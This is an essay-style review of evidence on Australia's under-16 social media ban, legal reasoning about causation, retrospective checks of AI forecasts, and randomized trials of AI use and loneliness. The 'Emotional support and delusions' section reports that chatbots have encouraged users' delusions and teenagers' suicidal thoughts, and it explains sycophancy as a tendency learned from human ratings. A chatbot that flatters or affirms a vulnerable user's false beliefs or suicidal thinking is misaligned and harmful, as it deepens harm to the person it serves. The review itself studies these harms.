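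The Star also reports that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the plan for another study, puts the number of young people expected to lose accounts at 1.19 million, which works out to about four restricted accounts for each of them. A child with accounts on four platforms could lose three and still use the fourth every day, so the number of restricted accounts is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media.

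Barnes and colleagues, a team led from the University of Newcastle in Australia, surveyed 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. They report that more than 85% of those under 16 still used a restricted platform. The true figure is probably higher, because their percentages count teenagers who dropped out of the study as having stopped. Of the roughly 310 under-16s who stayed in the study, 295 (95%) had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 96% before the law.

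Researchers estimated the law's effect using a method called regression discontinuity, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. A boy aged 15 years and 11 months is much like one aged 16 years and one month, but the law applies only to the younger boy. If the law works, daily social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

The estimated jump was 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result rules out very little. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in this calculation, and the team acknowledges that the study was too small.

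The simple before-and-after figures are more suggestive. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law reduced their daily use by 18 percentage points. But the same calculation for the restricted platforms alone gives a reduction of 8 points. A ban on ten platforms should affect use of those platforms most, so the larger figure is probably partly due to chance.

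A third survey found more compliance. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, questioned 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April. In the past week, 63.8% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, the share who complied was

1 − 63.8 / 87.1 ≈ 27%.

The researchers also asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to quit social media before they would too. Banned teenagers said 68% on average, but thought only 30% had quit. They also saw those who complied as less popular. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore expect compliance to fall unless platforms enforce the ban more strictly.

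Later surveys can check this prediction about use, though it relies on teenagers knowing what would persuade them. Some of eSafety's findings count against this prediction. The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. Bursztyn runs a company that develops digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both hold shares in it. These interests are relevant because the paper recommends adding other measures to the ban.

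The latest results, published in JAMA Pediatrics in December 2026, are no more encouraging for the government. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 (77%) had kept or created an account. They spent about as much time on social media in July 2026 as a similar group had in February 2024. The sample was small and the groups answered more than two years apart, so the comparison could miss a modest reduction.

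The government has defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that a law can reduce teenage drinking without ending it. But drinking ages are easier to enforce, because a shop assistant can ask for identification before selling alcohol. A teenager who loses a social media account can try another birth date a minute later.

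### Effects of the ban itself

The ban may have made some parents less aware of their children's social media use. In eSafety's survey, among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23% to 33%. Awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Some parents may have assumed that the law had worked. A parent who thinks a daughter is no longer on Snapchat is less likely to ask whether strangers are messaging her there.

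eSafety could detect this change because it questioned children and parents separately. A survey of parents alone would have recorded the same families as evidence that children had stopped.

The share of children using messaging services daily also rose, from 41% to 52%, and most of the increase was among girls. Use of Reddit and Pinterest rose too, though eSafety notes that children's choice of platforms may normally fluctuate. In every age group in the Newcastle survey, including those over 16, more teenagers said their messaging had increased than said it had decreased. Either something other than the ban caused part of the increase, or the ban had a spillover effect, with older teenagers following their younger friends to WhatsApp.

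So far, children do not appear to have replaced social media with AI. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants and companions. In the Newcastle survey, more teenagers said they had cut down on AI companions than said they had used them more.

In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, teenagers who obeyed the ban reported less pressure to check their phones and more good time with family and friends, but also more boredom and more difficulty keeping up with friends. These problems might shrink if most of their classmates obeyed it too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, a ban based on school grade instead of age, which would avoid splitting a class when some pupils turn 16 before others.

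### What a ban can reveal about cause

The law relies on a chain of steps in which platforms check ages, children lose their accounts, they spend less time on social media, and their health improves. So far the first steps have largely failed, so the surveys can't show whether spending less time on social media improves children's health.

Suppose that giving up social media improves a teenager's well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, as quitting Facebook improved adults' mood in 2020. If 27% comply, the average improvement is only

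0.06 × 0.27 ≈ 0.016 standard deviations.

A simple trial would need about 60,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 4,400 if everyone complied. The HomeNet experiment also failed because of noncompliance, as most of its control group went online.

Low compliance is an even greater problem for testing collective effects, because if only a quarter of teenagers obey the ban, many of them quit social media while their friends stay on it.

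Researchers also cannot observe Australia without the ban. They can partly make up for this by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over, but many 15- and 16-year-olds share a classroom, so the comparison would miss an effect on the whole peer group. Many Australians can also start learning to drive at 16, which may change how they spend their evenings.

Comparing years is also difficult because the ban is part of a wider set of planned online safety reforms, and several policies may change at once. In the months around the start of the ban, the government ran a campaign called "For the good of their wellbeing". Parents who had heard it might be more likely to notice, or imagine, an improvement in their children.

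Other countries may provide better comparisons. The British government announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from serving under-16s, and the French National Assembly voted for a limit of 15. If countries introduce bans in different years, researchers could compare them much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. But that study covered 775 colleges, and perhaps only a handful of countries will introduce bans. The first countries to do so may also be acting because their teenagers' mental health is at a low point, from which it might recover even without a ban.

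A ban could still provide a kind of evidence that deactivation experiments can't. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the claim about teenagers is about the effect of joining social media, whereas most trials measure the effect of quitting. Children who were eight when the law began will turn 16 in about 2033. If the ban is working by then, many of them will have grown up without accounts.

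Researchers would need to know what happened to both social media use and mental health:

| | Mental health improves compared with similar countries | Mental health does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Use falls sharply for several years | Supports the theory behind the law | Counts against a large harm from social media |
| Use hardly changes | Suggests another cause | Shows that the ban failed, but little about social media |

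An improvement in children's mental health would be stronger evidence that social media had harmed it if the improvement began after use had fallen and was larger in schools where more pupils had stopped. If their mental health stayed the same, TikTok might still have harmed it, because children could have replaced TikTok with another endless feed of videos.

### How courts decide what caused a harm

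American lawyers in injury cases often distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused the harm to the person suing. That person normally has to show that both are more likely than not. The product need not be the only cause. In California, for example, juries usually decide whether it was a substantial factor.

Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That 5% is not the probability that the claim is false, so a jury can reasonably accept a claim even when the studies behind it fall short of statistical significance, particularly if the jury also has evidence about the particular person.

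The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, shows how much that individual evidence can matter. An English inquest establishes how a person died but can't decide whether a company is liable. The coroner had to decide whether online material had, more likely than not, contributed more than minimally to her death, so the contribution didn't have to be large.

*Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), by the family's law firm, Leigh Day, reports the coroner's conclusion that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He did not find that social media had started her depression, which he described as a common condition at her age that had become a more serious illness.

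STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that a Pinterest executive told the inquest the site was not safe when Molly used it. Her family believed that some posts encouraged suicide, but a Meta executive thought those posts were safe. The coroner later recommended that the British government consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children online.

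In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million in damages. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

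The verdict is not evidence that social media caused the nationwide decline in teenagers' mental health, because the jury did not have to decide whether it did and a person who sues is not a typical user. A successful appeal would not necessarily count against the science either, because appeal courts mainly consider whether the judge applied the law correctly.

Statistics about a population can be a poor guide to what harmed one person. Some American courts have accepted evidence that a product more than doubles a risk as a way to show specific causation, meaning that the product harmed a particular plaintiff. In the British study of 14-year-olds, girls who used social media for five or more hours a day had 2.65 times the risk of depression of light users. If social media caused the whole difference, 100 out of every 265 depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway and 165 would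 not. The chance that it caused any one of these girls' depression would therefore be 165 / 265, or about 62%. On that evidence alone, all of them could win their cases, including the 38% who would have been depressed anyway.

Smaller effects lead to the opposite error. Facebook's arrival at American colleges had an effect equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. Among a million students, that would be 20,000 extra cases. But Facebook would be responsible for only 2 in every 27 cases, or about 7%, so no student could win a lawsuit with these figures alone. The calculation also counts only new cases, so it would miss someone whose existing depression became worse, as Molly Russell's did.

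It would be even harder to sue over a collective effect. A girl who never had an account might have lost touch with her friends because they stopped meeting in person, but she would have to show that a product she never used had harmed her.

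## Forecasts of AI's social effects that can already be checked

Social media had been in wide use for well over a decade before parliaments and juries acted on it. Chatbots have been popular for only four years, but people began predicting the effects of talking machines in the 1960s. Some of those predictions, and some later ones about AI, can now be checked.

Four well-known forecasts concern attachment to chatbots, job losses, machine-written propaganda and fake election videos. They are a poor sample because people remember some forecasts for looking right and others for failing in public. We could learn little about forecasters in general even from a random sample of four, because if two came true, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. But each forecast involves a chain of causes and effects, and we can check which steps happened.

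### Weizenbaum's warning about ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and applied a rule to them. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* explains that it could turn "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" meant. If no rule fitted, it replied with a phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum modelled it on a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming stupid. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes his example of a patient who does not take a psychiatrist's question about San Francisco's fishing fleet as a sign of ignorance.

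Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He proposed that this happens because people supply the understanding themselves. He had already written in 1966 that ELIZA showed how easily a machine could seem to understand, and so perhaps seem to deserve belief. "A certain danger lurks there," he added, in a passage reprinted in *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*.

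Others saw the program as a possible treatment. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had worked at a large state hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of terminals like telephone booths, where people could pay a few dollars to talk to an "attentive, tested and largely nondirective psychotherapist".

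Sagan's prediction that people would use computers for therapy has largely come true. Smithsonian magazine cites a 2025 study in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. It also cites studies in which people used chatbots for emotional support or therapy. Sagan was wrong that people would do this in booths, and wrong that the programs would be tested, since these chatbots remain largely unregulated.

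Weizenbaum's warning is harder to check. IEEE Spectrum presents it as a belief that humanity would collectively suffer from delusional thinking in the digital age. But his best-known sentence describes what he had already seen and includes no date or number. He mainly argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can, a moral claim that later events can't confirm.

Weizenbaum's evidence was also thin. Talbott (1995) objected in *And the Word Became Mechanical* that it is hardly delusional to assume an intelligence behind words, since until then words had always come from people. The secretary's request is even easier to explain, since her boss could have read what she was typing. When Weizenbaum suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying, as they would have if he had asked to read their diaries.

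Still, Weizenbaum noticed that people could confide in a program while knowing it was one, and he saw that this was important long before most people did. As late as 2015, the communication scholar Sandvig, in *What I'm Reading This Week*, described Weizenbaum's book as part of a debate that "has now passed by", citing its serious discussion of whether computers would serve as psychotherapists. ChatGPT appeared seven years later. Sandvig's assessment, like Forester's 1991 verdict on home shopping, depended on the year in which it was made.

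### Whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025

For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. The experts were not a random sample, but they all answered the same question, so nobody could select only the impressive forecasts afterwards.

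The optimists mostly argued from history. Vinton Cerf, who had forecast the number of internet users well, said that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed and that someone would have to make and service the new devices. Others thought ten years was too short for much to change. The pessimists expected automation to spread from factories to offices, and pointed out that law firms were already replacing clerks with software. One of them, Jerry Michalski, listed kinds of work he thought safe, including gardening, babysitting, coaching and editing, although editing is now one of the easiest jobs to give a chatbot.

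The United States had roughly 20 million more jobs in November 2025 than in August 2014, when Pew published the survey. Unemployment was 4.6%, down from 6.1% in August 2014, although Roytburg (2025) reported it as a four-year high. The mass unemployment that some pessimists feared had not occurred.

However, these figures don't show whether the experts were right, because nobody separately counts the jobs that AI creates and removes. If AI and robots had removed five million jobs and created four million while the rest of the economy added 21 million, total employment would have risen by 20 million even though the pessimists were right. John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, complained in 2014 that the survey did not offer the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict". The policy analyst Marjory Blumenthal warned that economic shocks could dwarf the effects of technology. In April 2020,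 the United States lost about 20 million jobs because of the pandemic.

By 2026 researchers could compare workers whose jobs were more and less exposed to AI. Economists at Stanford studied the payroll records of several million Americans. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports that employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and that it also grew in the most exposed occupations. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied new graduates, whom many people thought most vulnerable. In the summer of 2026, unemployment in this group did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this result.

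*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that, as expected, unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were not losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. If 100 people lose their jobs each month and each takes three months to find another, about 300 are unemployed at any time. If each takes four months, about 400 are unemployed, even though no more people are losing their jobs.

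If AI mainly slows hiring, as Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs*, layoff counts will miss most of its effect on employment, because the people affected are those who were not offered jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 job cuts attributed to AI since May 2023. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts are only about 0.3% of the total over that period. The true number could be even lower, since SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that both industry leaders and labour economists are sceptical of companies that blame AI for layoffs.

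The results from Kaymak and Fairlie and Wu may both be right, because graduates enter many occupations and a rise in unemployment in the most exposed ones could be too small to see in the average. It is also uncertain whether AI is the cause. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether people in an occupation could work remotely. Much of the work that AI can do can also be done from home, so moving that work abroad would leave much the same pattern in the data as giving it to AI.

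### OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses:

- misleading news articles;
- impersonating people online;
- abusive or faked posts on social media;
- spam and phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords and similar details.

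The proposed mechanism was cost, since people who spread falsehoods could produce far more of them if a machine did the writing. OpenAI gave no date. Its policy director, Jack Clark, said the company was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change after two or three more years of progress, according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*

OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It expected misuse to become more likely as such programs wrote more reliably, and it was right. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles attacking the United States, which mainstream Latin American news outlets then published. OpenAI's February 2026 update describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write friendly messages. One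 group often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf.

These were predictions about use. A later and bolder forecast, from a 2023 study involving OpenAI and quoted by The Decoder, was that language models would "likely transform online influence operations". The articles in Latin America show that propagandists find the models useful, but not that readers changed their minds. It is also hard to say how much influence operations would have to change to count as transformed.

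All four dangers that OpenAI named in 2019 required someone with bad intentions. OpenAI listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the benefits, along with writing assistants and translation. Some of the worst harms that people have since reported came from dialogue agents, in conversations where nobody was trying to deceive or exploit anyone.

### The elections of 2024

About 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote in 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024). That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was amplifying false information that could destabilize societies. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the nightmare was a sensational fake image, video or recording appearing within a day of the vote (Michigan Public,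 2024).

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster. They argued that AI makes lies cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines cases that Wired had collected from elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his voice to talk to voters. Without AI, each of the deceptive fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make.

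Other counts of AI-generated election content were also low. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral AI-generated items during the British, French and European Union elections. In the United States, the News Literacy Project collected almost 1,000 false or misleading items about the presidential race and linked 6% of them to generative AI. Cruder tricks, such as slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words, were seven times as common as items linked to generative AI.

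Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own forecast, and a count of known fakes does not show how many votes they changed. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) quotes experts who cautioned that the full story was not yet known. Farid's scenario needed only one successful fake, but that fake would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by about 230,000 votes in total, and Harris would have become president if she had won all three. A fake that decided the election would have had to make at least 115,000 people in those states switch sides, and nobody has documented one that had a similar effect.

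A count of deceptive fakes misses some possible effects. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoons made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable. He won the presidency, and the cartoons may have helped even though they fooled nobody. Politicians can also dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. According to PetaPixel, social media users were more likely to mistake real photographs for AI images than AI images for real photographs. This is a spillover, because fakes make it harder for honest people to be believed. OpenAI said in 2019 that the public would need to become more sceptical, but sceptical people will also doubt some things that are true.

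Whether the predicted harm is still likely depends on why it did not occur. Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* attributes its absence partly to AI tools that were not yet very good. In that case, the forecast may have been early, like Negroponte's forecast of a billion internet users, and the much better tools of 2026 should make the harm more likely. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that distribution and demand limit the harm, better tools will make little difference.

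### Warnings that change the outcome

A third possibility is that people heeded the warnings, which would make the forecast a self-defeating prediction in Merton's sense. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. If such precautions prevented serious harm, marking the forecast wrong would be unfair.

Any failed warning can be defended by saying that precautions prevented the harm, including the warning about AI misinformation in the 2024 elections. If that were true, there should have been more harm where precautions were weaker. The AI service Perplexity kept answering election questions. Meta had released its LLaMA model openly in 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence that anyone had used it to persuade voters on a large scale. They knew of no country that voted in 2024 where AI misinformation had the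 impact that people had feared. This suggests that precautions were not the main reason the harm failed to appear, though nobody has measured them country by country.

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 can be tested in a similar way, because the company released the full model in November 2019. If withholding it had been all that prevented a flood of fake articles, the flood should have come soon afterward, and it did not. GPT-2 probably wrote too badly to be worth misusing. OpenAI had said that only about half the model's samples were reasonable, even on familiar topics. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, praised the gradual release in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The delay at least did little harm and was easy to reverse, which is what Collingridge recommended when nobody knows a technology's effects.

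A warning can also help cause the event it describes. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The calls became one of the most widely reported election fakes of the year. Michigan Public reports that the Democratic consultant who commissioned them said he wanted to raise alarms about AI. The authorities fined him $6 million.

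### Emotional support and delusions

Journalists have increasingly reported on people, some with no history of mental illness, who developed paranoid or delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have said that chatbots encouraged their children's suicidal thoughts. The experts of 2014 gave little sign of expecting anything like this. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, wrote that an app could dial your mother's number and send her flowers, but could not "emotionally connect with her".

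The delusions linked to chatbots were partly foreseen. Weizenbaum had used the word "delusional" in 1976. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in Schizophrenia Bulletin whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought that talking with something that seems human but that the user knows is a machine might feed such delusions. Reports of cases became common about two years later.

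Weizenbaum's account didn't consider that a chatbot might endorse what people told it, which now seems important. ELIZA only turned people's statements into questions. Companies train modern chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A man who suspects that his neighbours are spying on him may therefore get encouragement instead of a question, for as long as he keeps talking. AI researchers had measured this tendency to agree, called sycophancy, by 2022. As with social media, whose parts people described separately in the early 1990s, the effects of combining sycophancy with what Weizenbaum described were much harder to foresee.

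News reports cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, because some users would develop delusions anyway. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, 100 million chatbot users would include 25,000 new cases a year even if chatbots were harmless, and many of those people would have described their delusions to a chatbot. A full record of a person's conversations could still show how their belief developed, much as Molly Russell's inquest examined what she had seen online.

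### Whether fiction prepared people for AI

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argues in *The Unpredicted*, on his blog The Technium, that science fiction missed the internet but foresaw AI in hundreds of stories, nearly all of them about disaster. He cites a 1963 chart in which Arthur C. Clarke sorted inventions into the long expected, including robots, and the unexpected. Kelly thinks a century of imagining what intelligent machines would do to society has made people fear AI before having any experience of it. He doubts that early regulation will work, because nobody knows which of the imagined harms will be real.

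Kelly overstates both parts of the contrast. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who live alone in small rooms, know thousands of others through a communication network and dislike meeting face to face. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), networked home terminals start answering any question, including how to get away with murder. On the other side, Isaac Asimov wrote about many helpful robots, and Iain M. Banks imagined superintelligent machines looking after a contented society. Kelly's description fits the best-known films better, which probably did more to shape public fears.

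People have long told stories about falling in love with artificial beings, but these stories did not reliably lead them to take the possibility seriously. Weizenbaum named his program after Eliza Doolittle in Shaw's *Pygmalion*, whose title refers to a Greek myth about a king who fell in love with a statue. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with a conversational program. Two years later, Sandvig still thought the debate about computer therapists was over. A story can make an outcome easy to imagine without giving anyone a reason to think it likely or any idea of when to expect it.

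A familiar story can also attract more attention than it deserves. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Americans worried about doctored photographs more than a century ago, and that a 1912 bill would have made it a crime to edit a picture of someone without their consent. Similar fears returned with GPT-2, LLaMA and photo-editing tools on phones. In a Pew survey that Schneier on Security cites, nearly eight times as many Americans expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the 2024 election as expected them to use it mostly for good. It is much easier to tell a story about a faked video before an election, which has a culprit, a victim and a date, than about a graduate who waits an extra month for a job offer and never learns why.

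These cases are too few to show whether rehearsal helps overall. As in the older audits, forecasters predicted how people would use the technology more accurately than they predicted the consequences. A fairer test would need a large collection of predictions about AI from before ChatGPT, like Book and Frontani's for the internet, including dull ones that are no longer quoted. Researchers could then check whether forecasters were more accurate about harms that novelists and film-makers had already imagined than about other harms.

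## Trials of AI chatbots and loneliness

Weizenbaum worried about people who confide in a machine, and most later research on chatbots and loneliness has also studied people who talk to AI for company or comfort. An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that AI may also affect loneliness among people who mainly use it to write e-mails and look things up.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

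*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. Robert Kraut, who led the HomeNet study in the 1990s, is a coauthor. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using all AI assistants for fourteen days and 319, the comparison group, to stop for one day. The comparison group in the 2020 Facebook experiment also took a short break.

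A browser extension blocked 36 AI services on participants' computers. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for new conversations, which revealed any use of ChatGPT on a phone. It could not detect the use of other AI assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Among those who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group stayed off AI for the agreed period.

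Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If quitting had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people than the one-day group, and the gap widened during the trial. Their working hours did not change significantly.

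Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, people from the two-week group were 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others.

Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. At the follow-up, emotional state had improved by an estimated 0.076, slightly more than people gained from quitting Facebook in 2020, but the margin of error ran from about −0.07 to 0.22.

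### Asking a chatbot instead of a friend

Few of these participants used AI mainly as a companion. In the first survey, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI answers questions people would otherwise have asked each other. Suppose a woman wants to know how long to roast a chicken. A few years ago she would have phoned her mother, who would also have asked about the children. Now a chatbot tells her in seconds, so she doesn't call. This form of displacement removes a conversation she would have had only because she needed something. She may never notice, since she didn't decide to talk to her mother less.

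Before the trial, it was just as plausible that AI would increase social contact by helping people finish their work sooner, leaving them more time for friends. The trial suggests that this was not the main effect for these users, because those who gave up AI reported more social contact and did not work significantly longer.

The researchers tested part of their explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They examined whether people's social lives one week into the trial could account for their loneliness at the end. Time spent socializing accounted for a 0.025 standard deviation reduction in loneliness, and satisfaction with social contact accounted for 0.054, or about half the overall effect. The two figures come from separate models and may overlap.

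The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. They randomly assigned people to give up AI, but not to enjoy their friends' company more. People who were already becoming less lonely might have enjoyed that company more as a result, rather than the other way around.

The analysis also leaves out the most interesting step, because nobody counted how many questions participants asked other people. At the end of the trial, the two-week group described in writing how their social lives had changed. Only 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people for help or company that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI. If only those people had become less lonely, each would have had to improve by about 1.3 standard deviations to produce an average improvement of 0.10, which is hard to believe. The true share is probably higher,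 since the question did not ask about this directly and people may not notice such small changes. Other responses mentioned more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%) and being more present in conversations (8.5%).

The effect of quitting did not depend on how much time people said they spent on AI each day. This suggests that free time was not the main cause, because if it were, the heaviest users should have gained most. People with the oldest accounts benefited more, which could mean that they had gradually lost the habit of asking others. But people who signed up early may differ in other ways, such as working in technical jobs. The trial gives some evidence that practical AI use increases loneliness, but how it does so remains partly unknown.

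### Reasons to doubt the result

The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but found one of 0.10. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but the margin of error still ran from about 0.01 to 0.19. An estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial like this would usually miss it, and any significant benefit it found would be at least three quarters too large. For this reason, the first trial to report an effect often overstates it, and a repeat may well find a smaller one.

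About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If the extra people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their absence would make quitting look more helpful than it was. For this to account for the whole effect, they would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the others, after adjusting for initial loneliness. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference could account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates.

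The follow-up result is less certain because only 442 of the 625 people took part. The estimate of 0.16 has a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.30, so it is not evidence that the benefit grew after the trial ended.

Participants also reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew what they had given up. In the follow-up survey, the two-week group reported spending considerably less time on AI than the other group did. However, the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have cut down on other assistants, or the records may have varied too much to show a difference. But participants may also have overestimated how much they had changed, and if so, they could also have overestimated how many people they saw.

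A general expectation of feeling better does not explain the results very well, because it should have improved reported mood at least as much as it reduced reported loneliness. If the $80 had any effect, it should also have affected mood. A narrower expectation, that life without AI is more sociable, would fit the results better.

People whose jobs depended on ChatGPT were unlikely to give it up for $40 a week, and if they had, they might have spent the two weeks working late instead of seeing friends. The trial also measured only the people who stopped. When they asked colleagues for help, the colleagues had extra conversations too, and may have enjoyed them or found them a nuisance. If a whole office stopped using AI, everyone would ask and answer more questions, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in the trial.

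### Trials that give people a chatbot

Most experiments have asked people to use a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot designed to provide company every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely after chatting than the control group. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, so some of the improvement was not due to the chatbot.

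*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which researchers asked people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall difference in loneliness or relationships between the groups, which totaled 183 people. With so few people, the margin of error would be about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, though adjusting for how lonely people were at the start could have reduced it. The trial could therefore easily have missed a benefit or harm of 0.10 standard deviations.

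*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants received $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

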